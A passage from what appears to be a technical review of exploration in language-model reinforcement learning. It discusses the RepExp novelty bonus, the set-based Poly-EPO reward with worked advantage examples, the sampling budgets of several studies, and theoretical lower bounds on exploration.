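Stronger models generally benefited more, probably because their representations better reflect differences that matter for correctness. RepExp did not help when the pool of responses was sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses then look novel without being correct. The protein experiment used a structure-prediction program instead of laboratory tests, which are the kind of expensive check that the method should reduce.

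RepExp reduces the number of checks needed to find a correct response, but it doesn't save computation. Suppose 63 of the 6,400 responses in the pool are correct. Checking them in random order takes 100 checks on average to find a correct one, so a learner that generates and checks responses one at a time needs to generate only about 100. If RepExp reduces the checks to 50, it saves 50 checks by generating 6,300 extra responses. This is worthwhile only if one check uses more resources than generating 126 responses. RepExp also can't select a response that isn't in the pool, and a response with a probability of one in a million is missing from 99.4% of pools this size.

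Another version avoids the pool by raising the probabilities of tokens that would make the text unlike earlier responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved fewer of 200 hard MATH problems this way than with ordinary sampling when it had few attempts, but more once it had over 512 to 640 attempts. The method needs at least one additional pass through the network per token, so a comparison at equal computation would allow ordinary sampling more attempts.

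In RL, Tuyls and colleagues' method, RepExp, adds a small bonus to each response's reward for novelty relative to the other responses in its group of eight. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with RepExp needed 80 attempts to match the pass@256 of the same model trained with ordinary GRPO, or 3.2 times fewer. The largest reduction across AIME, MATH and GSM8K was 13.4-fold. At large k, GRPO's pass@k fell below the original model's, while RepExp's matched or exceeded it. A simpler method that gives more reward to improbable correct responses did slightly better than RepExp on AIME up to k = 64, but worse at larger k.

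The bonus applies only if at least one response in the group is correct, because Tuyls and colleagues found that rewarding novelty in groups with only wrong answers hurt performance. RepExp can therefore preserve variety on problems the model sometimes solves, but it does not directly help the model find its first correct response to a problem.

### Rewarding sets of responses

Some recent methods reward a whole set of responses instead of scoring each one separately. The simplest gives a set of n responses a reward of 1 if any of them is correct, which makes pass@n the training objective. Orney, Ibn Hamid and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Poly-EPO* that a correct response then has an advantage of (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that a response is correct. For n = 8, this is 0.92 at p = 0.01 and 0.004 at p = 0.5, so training concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves.

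Their own method, Poly-EPO, also rewards variety in the reasoning. For each problem it does the following:

1. Draw N responses and check them.
2. Have a second language model group them by strategy.
3. Form all sets of n responses, and score each set by its average reward times the number of different strategies in it divided by n.
4. Give each response an advantage equal to the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

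Suppose four responses are scored in sets of two. Two responses are correct and use the same strategy, one is correct and uses another, and one is wrong and uses a third. The pair with a shared strategy scores 0.5, the two pairs of correct responses with different strategies score 1, and the three pairs that include the wrong response score 0.5. The correct response with the unusual strategy gets an advantage of +0.17, the other two correct responses get 0, and the wrong one gets −0.17.

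A wrong response can also get a higher advantage than correct ones. If three correct responses share a strategy, one wrong response uses another, and the sets have three members, the wrong response gets an advantage of about +0.03 and the correct ones −0.01. Orney and colleagues intend this, since an unfamiliar strategy may need several attempts before it works. But if every response is wrong, every set scores zero and the model learns nothing, as in ordinary GRPO.

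The Poly-EPO experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses per problem in each of two passes through the data, or about 850,000 responses in total. Poly-EPO raised pass@k by up to 20% on held-out problems, and its advantage generally grew with k. The base model overtook GRPO at k values as low as 32, and it also overtook a version of GRPO with a diversity bonus on single responses. The test problems included AIME 2026, which took place after Qwen3's release, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of the base model's results.

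For much of training, Poly-EPO also found at least one correct response on a larger share of training problems than GRPO did. This is more direct evidence of better exploration than the test scores, because the model learns from these responses. Poly-EPO also has to run a second model to group the responses, so equal numbers of responses do not mean equal computation.

### Sampling budgets

The studies' settings give a rough idea of how much text RL generates. In their comparison of algorithms, Yue and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 128 problems per round. Each response could run to 8,192 tokens, for a maximum of 8.4 million tokens per round. Tuyls and colleagues used eight graphics processors and drew 8,192 shorter responses per round for MATH and GSM8K, also with a maximum of 8.4 million tokens. For AIME they allowed longer responses, which raised the maximum to 33.6 million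 tokens per round.

A large run can use far more processor time. *SortedRL* reports that generation takes 70% of processor time when responses are long. If the same share applied to the Olmo 3 run, sampling used about 79,000 processor-hours. This estimate is only an illustration, because the actual share depends on response length and on how well the system keeps its processors busy.

Measuring coverage can require more samples than training does. For their test-time experiments on MATH, Tuyls and colleagues drew 6,400 responses to each of 5,000 problems, or 32 million per model. Their RL training on the same benchmark would take about 3,900 rounds to generate that many responses.

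### Benchmarks and worst-case bounds

If a base model solves a problem within 256 attempts, it probably needs only a moderate number of draws to find a correct response, so the lower bounds of Foster and colleagues and of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu do not make the problem infeasible. When a model loses the ability to solve such a problem after RL, as Yue and colleagues observed, something other than these bounds must be the cause, such as small groups or updates that favour common methods. A better algorithm might avoid that loss without contradicting any theorem.

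The bounds matter most on problems with no observed successes, where pass@k gives the least information. Success on such a problem after training would not refute the bounds, because the model may have learned the required method from an easier problem.

The theorems also describe how the computation needed for exploration grows with the number of features, the response length and the rarity of correct responses. Testing this would require changing one of these while holding the others fixed. Bansal and colleagues come closest among these studies because they control the pre-training data, but they compare only two model sizes and do not measure how many samples are needed to reach a given accuracy. Comparisons of publicly released models vary the data, the training recipe and the model together. No number of failed training runs can prove a lower bound, because a lower bound means that every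 possible algorithm would fail.
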